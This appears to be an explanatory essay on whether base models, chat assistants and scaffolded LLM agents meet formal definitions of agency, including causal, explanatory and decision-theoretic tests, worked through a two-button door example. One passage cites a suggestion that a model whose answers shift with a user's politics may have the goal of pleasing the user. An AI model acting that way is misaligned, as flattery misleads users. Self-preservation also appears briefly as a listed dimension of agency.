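# Do language models and scaffolded LLM agents count as agents under formal definitions?

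## What is being asked, and about which systems?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. In the last few years, software companies have built these models into systems that run commands, browse the web and edit files, and they sell many of these systems as "AI agents". The word "agent" is much older than these products. Economists, biologists, decision theorists, philosophers and computer scientists all use it, and some of them have defined it precisely enough to determine whether a particular system is an agent. The question is whether language models meet these definitions, and whether the systems built around them do.

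Whether language models and scaffolded LLM agents count as agents depends on the definition of an agent. It also depends on what "a language model" refers to, since much the same technology can finish a story, answer a customer or operate a computer.

### How a language model produces text

A model works on text in units called tokens. A token is often a whole common word and sometimes a piece of a rarer one. The program that cuts up the text, called a tokenizer, might split "highest" into "high" and "est". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, so the model's input is a list of integers. Its output is the probability, for every token in the vocabulary, that this token comes next.

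Next-token probabilities are enough to give a probability to a text of any length. For a text made of the tokens w₁ to wₖ, the chain rule of probability gives

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, build their account of language modelling on this identity.

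The weights are the numbers, from millions to over a trillion, that determine how the model turns the input list into probabilities. The developer sets them by training the model on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. During training, the true next token always becomes the following input, whatever the model predicted. When the model is in use, there is no true next token, so a program picks one from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. This step is called sampling, and it is usually random, so the same input can produce different texts.

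The context is the text the model receives as input when it produces its next token. Its maximum length, the context window, covers the model's output as well as its input (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt to an answer, and nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember the previous message because the surrounding program copies the earlier conversation into each new context. The model's behaviour can still change while the weights stay fixed, which is called in-context adaptation. For example, if the context includes a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, a large enough model will often continue the pattern.

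There are exceptions. Developers can collect the results of a model's actions and train the weights further on them, and some current methods do this in a cycle that blurs the line between training and use. For most applications, though, such an update is too slow to happen between one message and the next. Within a single conversation or task it is therefore reasonable to treat the weights as constant, which means that anything the model "learns" there has to be in the context. (This will matter a good deal for definitions that mention learning or adaptation.)

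### Three systems to judge

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with more questions, as if the text were an exam. It will continue text in the voice of a detective, a physicist or an anonymous forum user, depending on what the context makes likely.

Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant by training it further, usually starting with example instructions paired with good responses. They then use preference tuning, for instance reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's responses, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers adjust the first model's weights towards responses with high predicted scores. The resulting model still produces one token at a time, but it now has a steady persona, a character with apparent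 beliefs, aims and manner whose words the model produces. It also has a conversational format, in which it stops at the end of its turn and does nothing until the user writes again. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, observe that even leading models in this basic chat form work turn by turn and do not keep robust track of a task over long stretches.

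Many commercial chat products now let the model decide whether to search the web or run code. When a product does this, it belongs with the scaffolded systems. The term "chat assistant" is best kept for systems that only take in a message and return a reply.

In a scaffolded system, a program runs the model repeatedly and gives it tools and memory. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes how this works in Codex CLI, a programming tool that runs on the user's computer. Suppose the user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a project's README file. The program combines this request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the local environment, and sends the resulting context to the model. The model might output a request to run a command that prints the README. The program runs the command, appends the model's request and the printed file to the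 context, and queries the model again. This repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model outputs only a message to the user, with no tool requests.

The memory in this arrangement is a growing document. Codex sends the whole document with every query, so each context normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. When the document gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one and continues from that.

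Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that "an LLM cannot act; it can only produce text". Other software, called the scaffold, treats some of that text as commands and runs them. The scaffold consists of the loop, the tools, the memory store and the rules for what enters the context. Some engineers divide it further. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and modules attached to it. That distinction doesn't affect the arguments below.

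Reid and colleagues attribute much of the competence of current scaffolded systems to additional training of the model itself, notably reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the result, such as whether a piece of code works. So a scaffolded system usually differs from a chat assistant in its weights as well as in having a loop. Whether the agent, if there is one, would be the weights, the persona, the scaffold or the whole assembly is a separate question.

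### What engineers mean by "agent"

One definition has become popular among people who build these systems. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) writes, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison, a software developer who had earlier collected 211 definitions by asking on Twitter, thought that engineers had more or less settled on this one. Reid and colleagues similarly count a system as an AI agent only if it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats the loop.

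Weber, writing two months after Reid and colleagues, reports that the terminology has not converged, and uses a much looser definition that counts any prompt-and-response component as an AI agent, with or without tools. A chat assistant that answers one question and stops is an agent under Weber's definition but not under Reid and colleagues'. OpenAI used a third definition, which does not mention how the system is built, in an October 2025 press pack quoted by Willison (2025): "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user".

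Bent (2025) complains about this situation in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. Bent cites two papers from the same AI conference, one that uses "agents" for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and another that uses it for programs that learn hide-and-seek by trial and error. Bent worries that benchmarks for "agents" measure different things under one name, and that the confusion will spread to policy. Bent also quotes the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings, who had already warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

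Bent's remedy is a set of minimum requirements. The system must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through several steps of planning and execution, and keep some record of the state of its environment between interactions. According to Bent, basic chatbots fail the first requirement and stateless systems fail the third. Bent then rates the systems that pass on five scales, such as autonomy and temporal coherence, and calls the resulting property "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency".

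Willison and Bent disagree less than their titles suggest, since Willison was speaking of engineers and Bent of the whole field and its public. Even among engineers, "settled" looks too strong, given Weber's report a year later. But the word "agent" still has some meaning. Weber surveyed 22 systems and found that where vendors have changed the label from "copilot" to "agent", the design has tended to change as well. Instead of asking the user to confirm each step, the systems tend to carry out several steps and show the user only the outcome.

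The label "agent", then, mostly describes how someone built a system. It doesn't settle whether the system is an agent in any further sense, and some people who use the label say so. Reid and colleagues explain that by an agent that "plans" they mean one that produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. Willison writes that humans can form their own goals and take responsibility for pursuing them, and that AI agents, "despite the name", can do neither.

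### What a formal criterion does

A formal criterion takes a description of a system and returns a verdict on whether it is an agent, or a degree of agency. The description has to specify, among other things, what belongs to the system, what it observes, what it can do, and how its observations affect its actions. Suppose a ten-line script uses a button-pressing tool to press the left button repeatedly until a door opens. The script has a tool, a loop and a stopping condition that one could call a goal, so it lacks only a language model to meet the popular engineering definition. It might still fail a formal criterion, for example because it would press left whatever the button did.

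Mathematical notation alone does not make a criterion formal in this sense. Arunkumar and colleagues write an LLM-based agent as a tuple ⟨S, O, M, T, π⟩ of environment states, observations, memory, tools and a policy, which is the rule, possibly random, that maps what a system has observed to what it does. The tuple is a useful blueprint for how such systems work when built as intended, but it contains no test that a system with all five components could fail. The definition in van Duijn and colleagues comes closer to a test. Under it, agents act, observe the effects, and use the feedback "to adapt their action policy", and one can check whether a given system uses feedback this way.

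The relevant criteria fall into five families. Causal criteria count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Explanatory criteria count it as an agent to the extent that treating it as pursuing a goal explains or predicts what it does. Decision-theoretic criteria require an agent's choices to be consistent enough to be described as maximising the expected value of a utility function, a single numerical ranking of outcomes. Boundary criteria require a boundary, usually a statistical one, that separates the inside of the system from its surroundings while letting influence pass through perception and action. The last family, which comes largely from thinking about living things, requires that an agent set its own goals or that its activity keep it in existence.

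Some of these ideas are decades older than language models. For some pairings of definition and system a researcher has published a verdict, and for others nobody has, so that one can only apply the definition and see what follows. A verdict of the latter sort carries less authority, and it is only as good as the description that goes in. (Who chooses the description, and how much the choice affects the result, is a difficulty for published verdicts as well.)

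### The two-button task

A small example makes the criteria easier to compare. A door has two buttons. Pressing the left button opens it with probability 0.9, and pressing the right button opens it with probability 0.1. Each press is independent, and the door shuts again after it opens. Someone may swap the wiring, which switches the two probabilities without changing how the buttons look.

With the usual wiring, always pressing left opens the door nine times in ten. After a swap the same habit succeeds one time in ten. Pressing at random succeeds half the time under both. To do well under both, a system needs information about the wiring, and the results of its own presses supply some. If s is the probability of a swap before a press, and a left press then fails, Bayes' rule gives

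P(swapped | failure) = 0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1(1 − s)).

Starting from s = 0.1, one failure raises the probability of a swap to 0.5, and a second failure in a row raises it to 0.9. So after two failed presses, the right button is a much better choice. This calculation shows how much evidence is available, but a given system may not use it this way, or at all.

The base model receives the task as a fictional story. In it, a woman has pressed the left button all morning and the door has nearly always opened. The text stops at "she now reaches out and presses the". The model assigns some probability to "left" and some to "right", and sampling picks one. If the program keeps running, the model also produces the next sentence, in which the door opens or stays shut. There is no actual door, and the model generates both the action and its result.

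A user describes the buttons to a chat assistant and asks which one to press. Suppose the assistant answers "left". The user may ignore the advice, or follow it and never say what happened. If the user does report that the door stayed shut, the report becomes part of the context for the next answer.

The scaffolded system has a tool that presses a button. When the model outputs a request for a left press, the scaffold carries it out on a real or simulated door, then adds a line of text recording the result to the context before querying the model for the next press. The weights don't change between the first press and the twentieth, and if the scaffold deleted the record of earlier presses, the model would have the same context for the twentieth press as for the first.

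Information about a swap in the wiring therefore reaches each system differently. The scaffolded system can get it from the results of its own presses, while the chat assistant can get it only from what the user chooses to report. The base model has no wiring except what the text implies, so the swap has to be written into the text.

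## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If someone swapped the wiring in the two-button task, a person who wanted the door open and knew about the swap would press right. A script that always presses left would keep pressing left and nearly always fail.

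The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that reasons move an agent's behaviour. A firm, for example, charges the price it expects to bring in the most profit, and would change it if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent.

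Observing the rock in use would never reveal this. The paper makes the same criticism of definitions based on how well a goal compresses a description of what a system does. We have to ask what the system would do in circumstances that may never arise, and causal models let us ask that precisely.

### The mouse, the ice and the cheese

A causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation for how its value depends on other variables and on chance. If one variable directly affects another, the second is called the child of the first. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with another and seeing what else changes.

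In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three in a row and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. So D affects X, and X affects U.

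D, X and U are object-level variables, which describe what happens in a single round. Each also has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its causes. For X, this is the slipperiness of the ice, p; for U, the rule for where the cheese goes, q; and for D, the mouse's policy. Making the ice more slippery doesn't change where the cheese goes, but it may well change the mouse's policy. Causal modellers often assume that mechanisms are independent of each other, but the test for agency relies on links like the one between the ice and the policy.

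With the numbers above, a mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and a mouse that goes left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone changes q to 0.1, these two figures trade places, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The same happens if q stays at 0.9 and p drops to 0.25, because the mouse then usually ends up on the side it did not choose. The policy therefore responds both to the cheese and to the ice.

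The two responses differ in kind, since the ice matters to the mouse only as a means of getting to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate them with the notion of a terminal edge. A link from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of a variable V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W's effects on its children.
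2. V's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism once the experimenter has cut V's effects on its own children.

The experimenter cuts an effect by changing the child variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its causes. The system under test must be able to find out about this change.

The link from the cheese rule to the mouse's policy is terminal because it meets both conditions. It meets the first because U has no children, so there is nothing to cut. It meets the second because, if the mouse's position did not depend on its choice, moving the cheese would give the mouse no reason to change its policy. The link from the ice to the policy fails the first condition, because the mouse would stop responding to how slippery the floor is if the reward no longer depended on the mouse's position.

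A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge runs out of its mechanism. This makes D a decision, U a utility and X neither. One advantage is that nobody has to state in advance what the mouse wants, because the experiments identify the goal along with the decision.

The authors prove that the procedure labels everything correctly, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Decision-makers must choose optimally after every intervention. They must break ties between equally good policies by a fixed ordering, so that they never switch for no reason. The experimenter must be able to set any mechanism to any deterministic rule. Under weaker assumptions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may label some other variables as decisions too. (The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes, a matter for the comparison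 of definitions later.)

### Thermostats, trained policies and the processes that made them

Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually change what they do when they learn that the consequences have changed, and it is easy to inform them in ordinary language. They do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on in cold weather even if someone had altered the heater so that it cooled the room.

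The thermostat's engineers would presumably have designed it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room. So the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and counts as an agent under the definition.

The authors treat reinforcement learning in the same way. A system tries out actions in an environment, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy towards those that earn more reward. Developers typically freeze the policy when training ends. According to the authors, a frozen policy "in general" won't be an agent, since it would do the same things if its actions came to have different effects. The training process would be an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

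A reader commenting on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* objected that most people think of agents as physical things, and that a thing plus the history of its making is an odd candidate for an agent. *Discovering Agents* accepts that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but defends it as an insight, since simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. That defence seems right for the thermostat, which turns the heater on in the cold because an engineer wanted a warm room.

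The conclusion about training extends fairly easily to language models, although this is an application of the definition and not a claim made in the paper. If the developers of a base model had scored its predictions by a different rule, training would have produced different weights. Under the definition, the training process is therefore an agent whose decisions are predictions and whose utility is the prediction score. Likewise, if the tools used in later training had worked differently, that training would have produced a model that used them differently. But someone who asks whether an "AI agent" is an agent usually means the finished system, with its weights fixed.

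### Running the test on the two buttons

The verdicts in this part come from applying the definition to the two-button task. Where a verdict depends on how a language model would respond, it describes what an experimenter should look for, not an experimental result.

To match the mouse example, the task needs three variables: which button the system presses, which of two circuits the press activates, and whether the door opens. One circuit opens the door 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone can reverse the buttons' effects either by crossing the wires behind the buttons, which is like changing the ice, or by swapping the two circuits where they meet the door, which is like moving the cheese. An agent whose utility is the open door would respond to both changes. If the buttons were disconnected from the circuits, it would stop responding to swaps at the door.

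If someone crosses the scaffolded system's wires without notice, its next press cannot reflect the change. That is true of any system, so it does not count against this one. Kenton and colleagues require that the system have some way of responding to the change. In their mouse example, the mouse goes through many rounds under the new conditions, and the experimenter measures its policy only after it has finished learning from earlier rounds. A change that affects just one later round is an object-level intervention, and they do not expect the mouse to adapt to it.

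The scaffolded system can get comparable information from the record of its own presses, where two failures in a row are already good evidence of a swap. If the system then changes to the right button and mostly stays with it, its behaviour has responded to the wiring without anyone telling it about the swap. If the scaffold deletes the results of the presses, the same model will fail the test, however capable it is.

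Announcing the swap makes the test slightly different. If the experimenter writes "the wires have been crossed" into the context after each swap, the wiring influences the system only through the experimenter. If the experimenter announces a swap that never took place, and the system presses right ten times, fails nine times and presses right again, it is responding to the notice rather than the wiring.

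The next step is to disconnect the buttons. The context includes a statement that they are dead, and the results confirm it, since the door now opens at times unrelated to the presses. The second condition requires that changes at the door no longer affect the policy. The system can settle on any policy, such as always pressing left.

This part of the test is harder to pass than it looks. A short script that switches buttons after two failures in a row handles a swap quite well. With dead buttons, however, it would stay on one button for long stretches if the door often opened by itself, and keep changing buttons if the door seldom did. The script fails the second condition because its presses would still depend on the door's behaviour when they could no longer affect it. A language model in the same loop might behave the same way, or it might act on the information that the buttons are dead.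 We would have to test it to find out.

The published procedure is also hard to apply to language models because it tests whether the policy is exactly the same before and after each intervention. A language model's output probabilities shift slightly with almost any change in its context, even an irrelevant one. On a strict reading, nearly every system built on a language model would fail, because its policy would still change with the door after the buttons stopped working. The procedure's assumption about ties rules out such irrelevant variation. An experimenter working with real models would have to choose a tolerance instead, and the result would depend partly on that choice.

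The chat assistant's action is a piece of advice, which affects the door only if the user follows it. If the user mentions that the wires have been crossed and the assistant changes its recommendation from left to right, this does not show that it adapted to the new effect of its advice on the door. A system whose utility was the accuracy of its answer would make the same change, whether or not anyone ever pressed a button.

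To tell the two apart, the experimenter can change what the advice does. For example, the wiring could be normal while the user announces that they will press the opposite of whatever the assistant recommends. An assistant whose utility is the open door would then recommend right, while one whose utility is accuracy would still name left as the better button. Other utilities are possible. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing in 2023 for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which shares several members with the *Discovering Agents* team, suggest that a model whose answers shift with the user's politics might have the goal of pleasing the user. So a chat assistant could pass the test as some kind of agent without being one that tries to open doors.

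If nobody announces the swap and the user never reports a result, the assistant fails the test.

**The base model.** In the story about the woman at the door, the only door is fictional. Rewrite the story so that she watches an electrician cross the wires, and "right" probably becomes a more likely continuation. Now let the electrician come at night, while she is asleep. The reader knows about the swap and she doesn't. The best prediction is still "left", since that is what she would do, even though within the story it will probably fail. The model's output depends on what the text makes likely, and the state of the door matters only so far as it affects that. With the open door as the supposed utility, the base model fails. (The woman might pass, as a character inside the story. Whether a character could be the agent is a question about the parts of the system, which comes up later.)

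The one real effect of a base model's output is that the sampling program adds it to the text. Someone could alter the program so that it wrote "right" every time it sampled "left". At first the model would assign the same probabilities as before, because its context would be unchanged. After a few substitutions the text would contain a run of right presses, and a model trained to continue text seems more likely to extend the run than to compensate for it.

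### Does news in the context change the policy?

The favourable verdict on the scaffolded system depends on treating a change in its presses as a change in its policy, which can be disputed. The weights define a single function from contexts to outputs, and the swap doesn't change that function. On this view, a record of failed presses is just another input, like a thermostat's temperature reading, and the scaffolded system is a frozen policy, which Kenton and colleagues say is generally not an agent.

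The formalism allows this reading. A decision rule maps the information available at a decision to an action, and that information is represented by object-level variables. If the modeller includes the whole context as a variable that the system observes, the rule never changes, so the system does not count as an agent, however well it chooses which buttons to press.

The argument excludes too much, because if a fixed function from inputs to outputs disqualifies the scaffolded system, it also disqualifies the mouse and humans. The mouse learns from previous rounds, but a modeller could include its entire history as a variable that it observes. Its moves would then also follow from one fixed rule, set by the workings of its brain, that maps histories to moves. The same is true of people. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because one can tell them that the consequences of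 their actions have changed, and a language model gets such news in the same way.

Two members of the same team, Richens and Everitt, later adopted a definition in which information about a change in the environment is an input to the agent's policy. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), they write the policy of an adapting agent as π(d | pa_D, σ), the probability of the decision d given what the agent observes, pa_D, and how the environment has changed, σ. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. The doctor knows this and has to make good decisions straight away, without first experimenting on the patients. Richens and Everitt call this adaptation, and it involves no retraining.

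The commenter on *Discovering Agents* also doubted that there is a clear boundary between the two levels. The paper describes repeated rounds, with mechanisms that stay fixed during a round and change between rounds. The commenter pointed out that a person who reflects on what they are doing can drop a policy after a single event, and that other people who know this will take it into account. A single event can thus be a cause of a policy, and this model of separate rounds leaves out that kind of influence.

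Not every response to an input is a change of policy. A thermostat does one thing in a cold room and another in a warm one, but this does not make it an agent under the definition, because a reading of 15 degrees does not show what the heater does. A thermostat would adapt to the effects of its actions if it recorded the temperature after each use of the heater and reversed its rule when "heating" kept making the room colder. It seems reasonable for the definition to treat such a device differently from an ordinary thermostat.

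This suggests a workable criterion, which is whether the system would come to act differently in the same present situation if only the effects of its actions changed and the results reached it as they normally do. The scaffolded system can pass. The door and the buttons look the same before the twentieth press as before the first, but the system now has a record of what the earlier presses achieved. A frozen reinforcement-learning policy with no memory cannot pass, though one that kept a record and used it could. The phrase "in general" in the published verdict leaves room for this exception.

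The criterion is fairly easy to meet. A program of perhaps fifty lines could estimate how often each button works, press the better one, and always press left when the estimates are too close to tell apart. With sensible settings, it would nearly pass both halves of the two-button test. Anyone who finds this absurd will want a stricter definition, but Kenton and colleagues meant to include simple agents, and they say that some other accounts have agents "in a much stronger sense" in mind.

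Whether a system counts as an agent under this test also depends on the timescale. MacDermott and colleagues propose extending the framework with interventions on mechanisms at different timescales, from evolutionary to human, to measure how fast a system adapts. Nothing adapts while a language model produces a single token. Over twenty presses, the model together with its record can adapt. Over months, developers retrain the model, and all three kinds of system then change along with the world. To say that an LLM agent "can't adapt because its weights are fixed" is to confuse adaptation over twenty presses with adaptation through retraining.

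### Degrees of adaptation

MacDermott and colleagues apply Dennett's ranking of how creatures adapt to language models. Darwinian creatures adapt by evolution, Skinnerian ones by experience, Popperian ones by planning and Gregorian ones by learning from others. Language models "likely fall on the highest, Gregorian, level", they write, because people can teach the models things in the prompt and the models learn a great deal from humans during pre-training.

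Only the first of these reasons concerns the finished model. By the reasoning Kenton and colleagues apply to reinforcement learning, what a model learned from human text during training is evidence about the training process. The ranking also classifies kinds of adaptation, and a high rank does not show that the system has a goal. A base model can pick up an unfamiliar task from a few worked examples in its context, which seems to make it Gregorian, but it fails the two-button test when utility is defined as the door being open.

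The same authors break agency down into eight dimensions. Four describe how a system adapts: how quickly, how effectively, across what range of environmental changes (robustness), and across what range of goals (retargetability). The other four are degrees of freedom, influence on the world, coherence in pursuing a long-term goal, and self-preservation. They also suggest two candidates for the list, how separate a system is from its environment and how much information it has about that environment. A system can do well on some dimensions and badly on others. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, for example, is more coherent than a human in pursuing a goal but has far fewer options.

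Under this scheme, a scaffold makes a model more of an agent without changing its weights. Tools give it more options and more influence, and the results they return give it more information and a faster way to adapt. Influence also depends on deployment. MacDermott and colleagues note that a language model has much more influence when millions of people use it than when only its developers do. They also discussed coherence, observing that the language agents of 2023, such as AutoGPT, quickly veered off course. That observation is weak evidence about later systems.

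### What a system must know in order to adapt

Richens and Everitt proved that any system with low regret across a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is the amount by which a policy's expected utility falls short of the best possible, and a causal model predicts both the usual course of events and the results of interventions. For small regrets, the error in the model grows in proportion to the regret, and at zero regret the model is exact.

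The proof describes how an observer could read the causal model off the system's choices. Treat each press as a bet on one of two hidden facts, whether the left button would work this time and whether the right one would. The observer tells the system that there is a probability m that the left button is dead. Left then works with probability 0.9(1 − m), and right still works with probability 0.1. A system that always makes the better bet changes from left to right at m = 8/9. An observer who sees it change there can infer that the left button is normally nine times as reliable as the right one, even if the system never reports a probability. With enough mixtures of changes to enough variables, the observer can recover the whole causal structure behind the utility. (There are exceptions, but only for environments with very finely tuned parameters.)

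The theorem applies only if the system can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. The proof also covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment, such as classifying an image or betting on a hidden fact. This restriction fits poorly with a definition of agency based on the effects of actions, although the authors expect that the result can be extended. Next-token prediction during training does have the form the proof requires, since the model's prediction never changes the text it is predicting.

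A second theorem deals with actions that do affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a system that receives a goal and then acts in an environment with fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. It can also offer alternatives, of which achieving any one is enough. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the system succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy. Then an observer can recover each transition probability P from the system's choices with an error of at most

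√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The button example satisfies the conditions if the wiring is left alone. Suppose the system's goal can be met in two ways. It can press the left button first and then have the door open on at most r of the next ten left presses, or it can press the right button first and then have the door open on more than r of them. The first press shows which outcome the system is aiming for. If a left press opens the door 90% of the time, the best first press is right for every r up to 8 and left from 9. An observer who saw a system that always makes the best choice switch from right to left between r = 8 and r = 9 could infer that the true rate is between about 0.84 and 0.93.

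For an imperfect system with δ = 0.1, the formula bounds the error at 0.1 at depth 21 (ten presses) and at about 0.03 at depth 201. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell at roughly the predicted rate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

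They also prove that systems that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. To open the door on the next press, a system only needs to know which button is more likely to open it. A chat assistant that answers one question about the buttons and stops is in this position, so a perfect answer would be no evidence that it had learned how often each button works.

The 2024 theorem is about coping with new environments, while the 2025 theorem is about pursuing new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge. A system could therefore fully meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem and still be unable to adapt if its actions began to have different effects.

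The 2025 proof assumes a deterministic policy and a fully observed environment, but language models sample their outputs and receive information about the world only through text. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. With random policies, the result holds only for δ below one half. This is because a system that chose between the two bets above by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best policy, but its choices would reveal nothing.

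Cifuentes points out a strange consequence of the extension to partly observed environments. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so a system can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer to observations instead, a system may be able to succeed without knowing the underlying world at all. This matters for scaffolded systems, which receive a line of text stating that the door has opened. What they need to know depends on whether their goal is for the door to be open or to receive that line of text.

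If a scaffolded system kept its regret low across swaps, dead buttons and announced odds, it would have to encode how reliable each button is. That information could be in the record of presses rather than in the weights, which were fixed before anyone built the door. The weights would then supply only the ability to use the record. A few well-handled button presses are far from enough evidence of the wide-ranging competence that the theorems require.

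The theorems also don't show that a system with a world model is an agent. Richens and Everitt describe earlier work on a small language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they edited it, the model's predictions changed to match. The model had learned this representation from predicting sequences, without being trained to win. Richens and colleagues also mention safety proposals that rely on passive oracles, which are "essentially world models", to avoid building agents.

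The phrase "world model" is also too imprecise to establish much by itself. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. The theorems concern this last sense. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the system uses the model to plan.

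## Is its behaviour best explained as the pursuit of a goal?

The causal test looks at what a system would do if its actions had different effects. Dennett looked instead at how people explain a system, and distinguished several "stances" they can take. In the physical stance, they predict what the system will do from the laws of physics and what they know of its physical makeup. In the intentional stance, they suppose that it has beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Someone playing chess against a computer can hardly predict its moves from the currents in its circuits, so they take the intentional stance and expect it, for example, to capture an undefended queen.

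Some philosophers accept interpretationism. On the formulation quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this view allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and does not require consciousness. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the slightly weaker position that if it is useful to ascribe agency to AI systems, that is at least good evidence that they are agents, although a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users.

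Others distrust the method because people apply it so readily. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes an instinct to infer mental states in anything that can converse, and considers this a misconception for language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that the models have the forms of agency that people attribute to them. A formal criterion can at least avoid relying on this instinct, because it replaces the human observer with a calculation.

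### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways to explain a system's behaviour. A device explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Any system can be described either way, so the question is which description predicts its behaviour better.

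They informally discuss three examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but Newtonian physics does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer, for which they use AlphaGo. AlphaGo contains a network that can play go well without searching ahead. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but describing its rule takes a huge list of weights, while the description "it wants to win at go" is short. So even a purely reactive system can be a strong case for the intentional stance. This is relevant to language models, which also turn an input into an output with fixed weights.

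If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the agent explanations give to the observed outputs, and M_d is the probability that the device explanations give to them. M_g is a weighted average over possible goals and M_d is one over possible rules. Averaging penalises flexibility, because a collection of rules that could have fitted almost any behaviour gives little probability to the behaviour that actually occurred.

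Orseau and colleagues tried this on a simulated figure in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanations had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device explanations predicted each move from the previous move and whatever was directly ahead. When the figure went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they favoured a device by hundreds of millions to 1. The odds still favoured an agent when the figure took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach. They favoured a device when it followed the walls, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts that path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

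### Ten presses, explained both ways

Applying the method to the two-button task requires a label that shows which way the wiring currently runs. A system presses the working button ten times, and someone swaps the wiring after the fifth press, so the system presses left five times and then right five times.

Suppose that the agent explanation has two equally likely goals, opening the door and keeping it shut, and that an agent presses the wrong button for its goal 5% of the time. The probability of the ten presses is

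½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.30.

A device that ignores the label presses left with some fixed but unknown probability. If every value of that probability is equally likely, the average chance of five lefts followed by five rights is 5! × 5! / 11! = 1/2772. The odds in favour of an agent are then about 830 to 1.

A device that reads the label can have a different probability of pressing left under each wiring. Its average chance of making five identical presses under one label is 1/6, so its chance of making all ten is 1/36, and the odds in favour of agency drop to about 11 to 1. The same ten presses are therefore overwhelming or fairly modest evidence of agency, depending on how sophisticated a device the observer considers.

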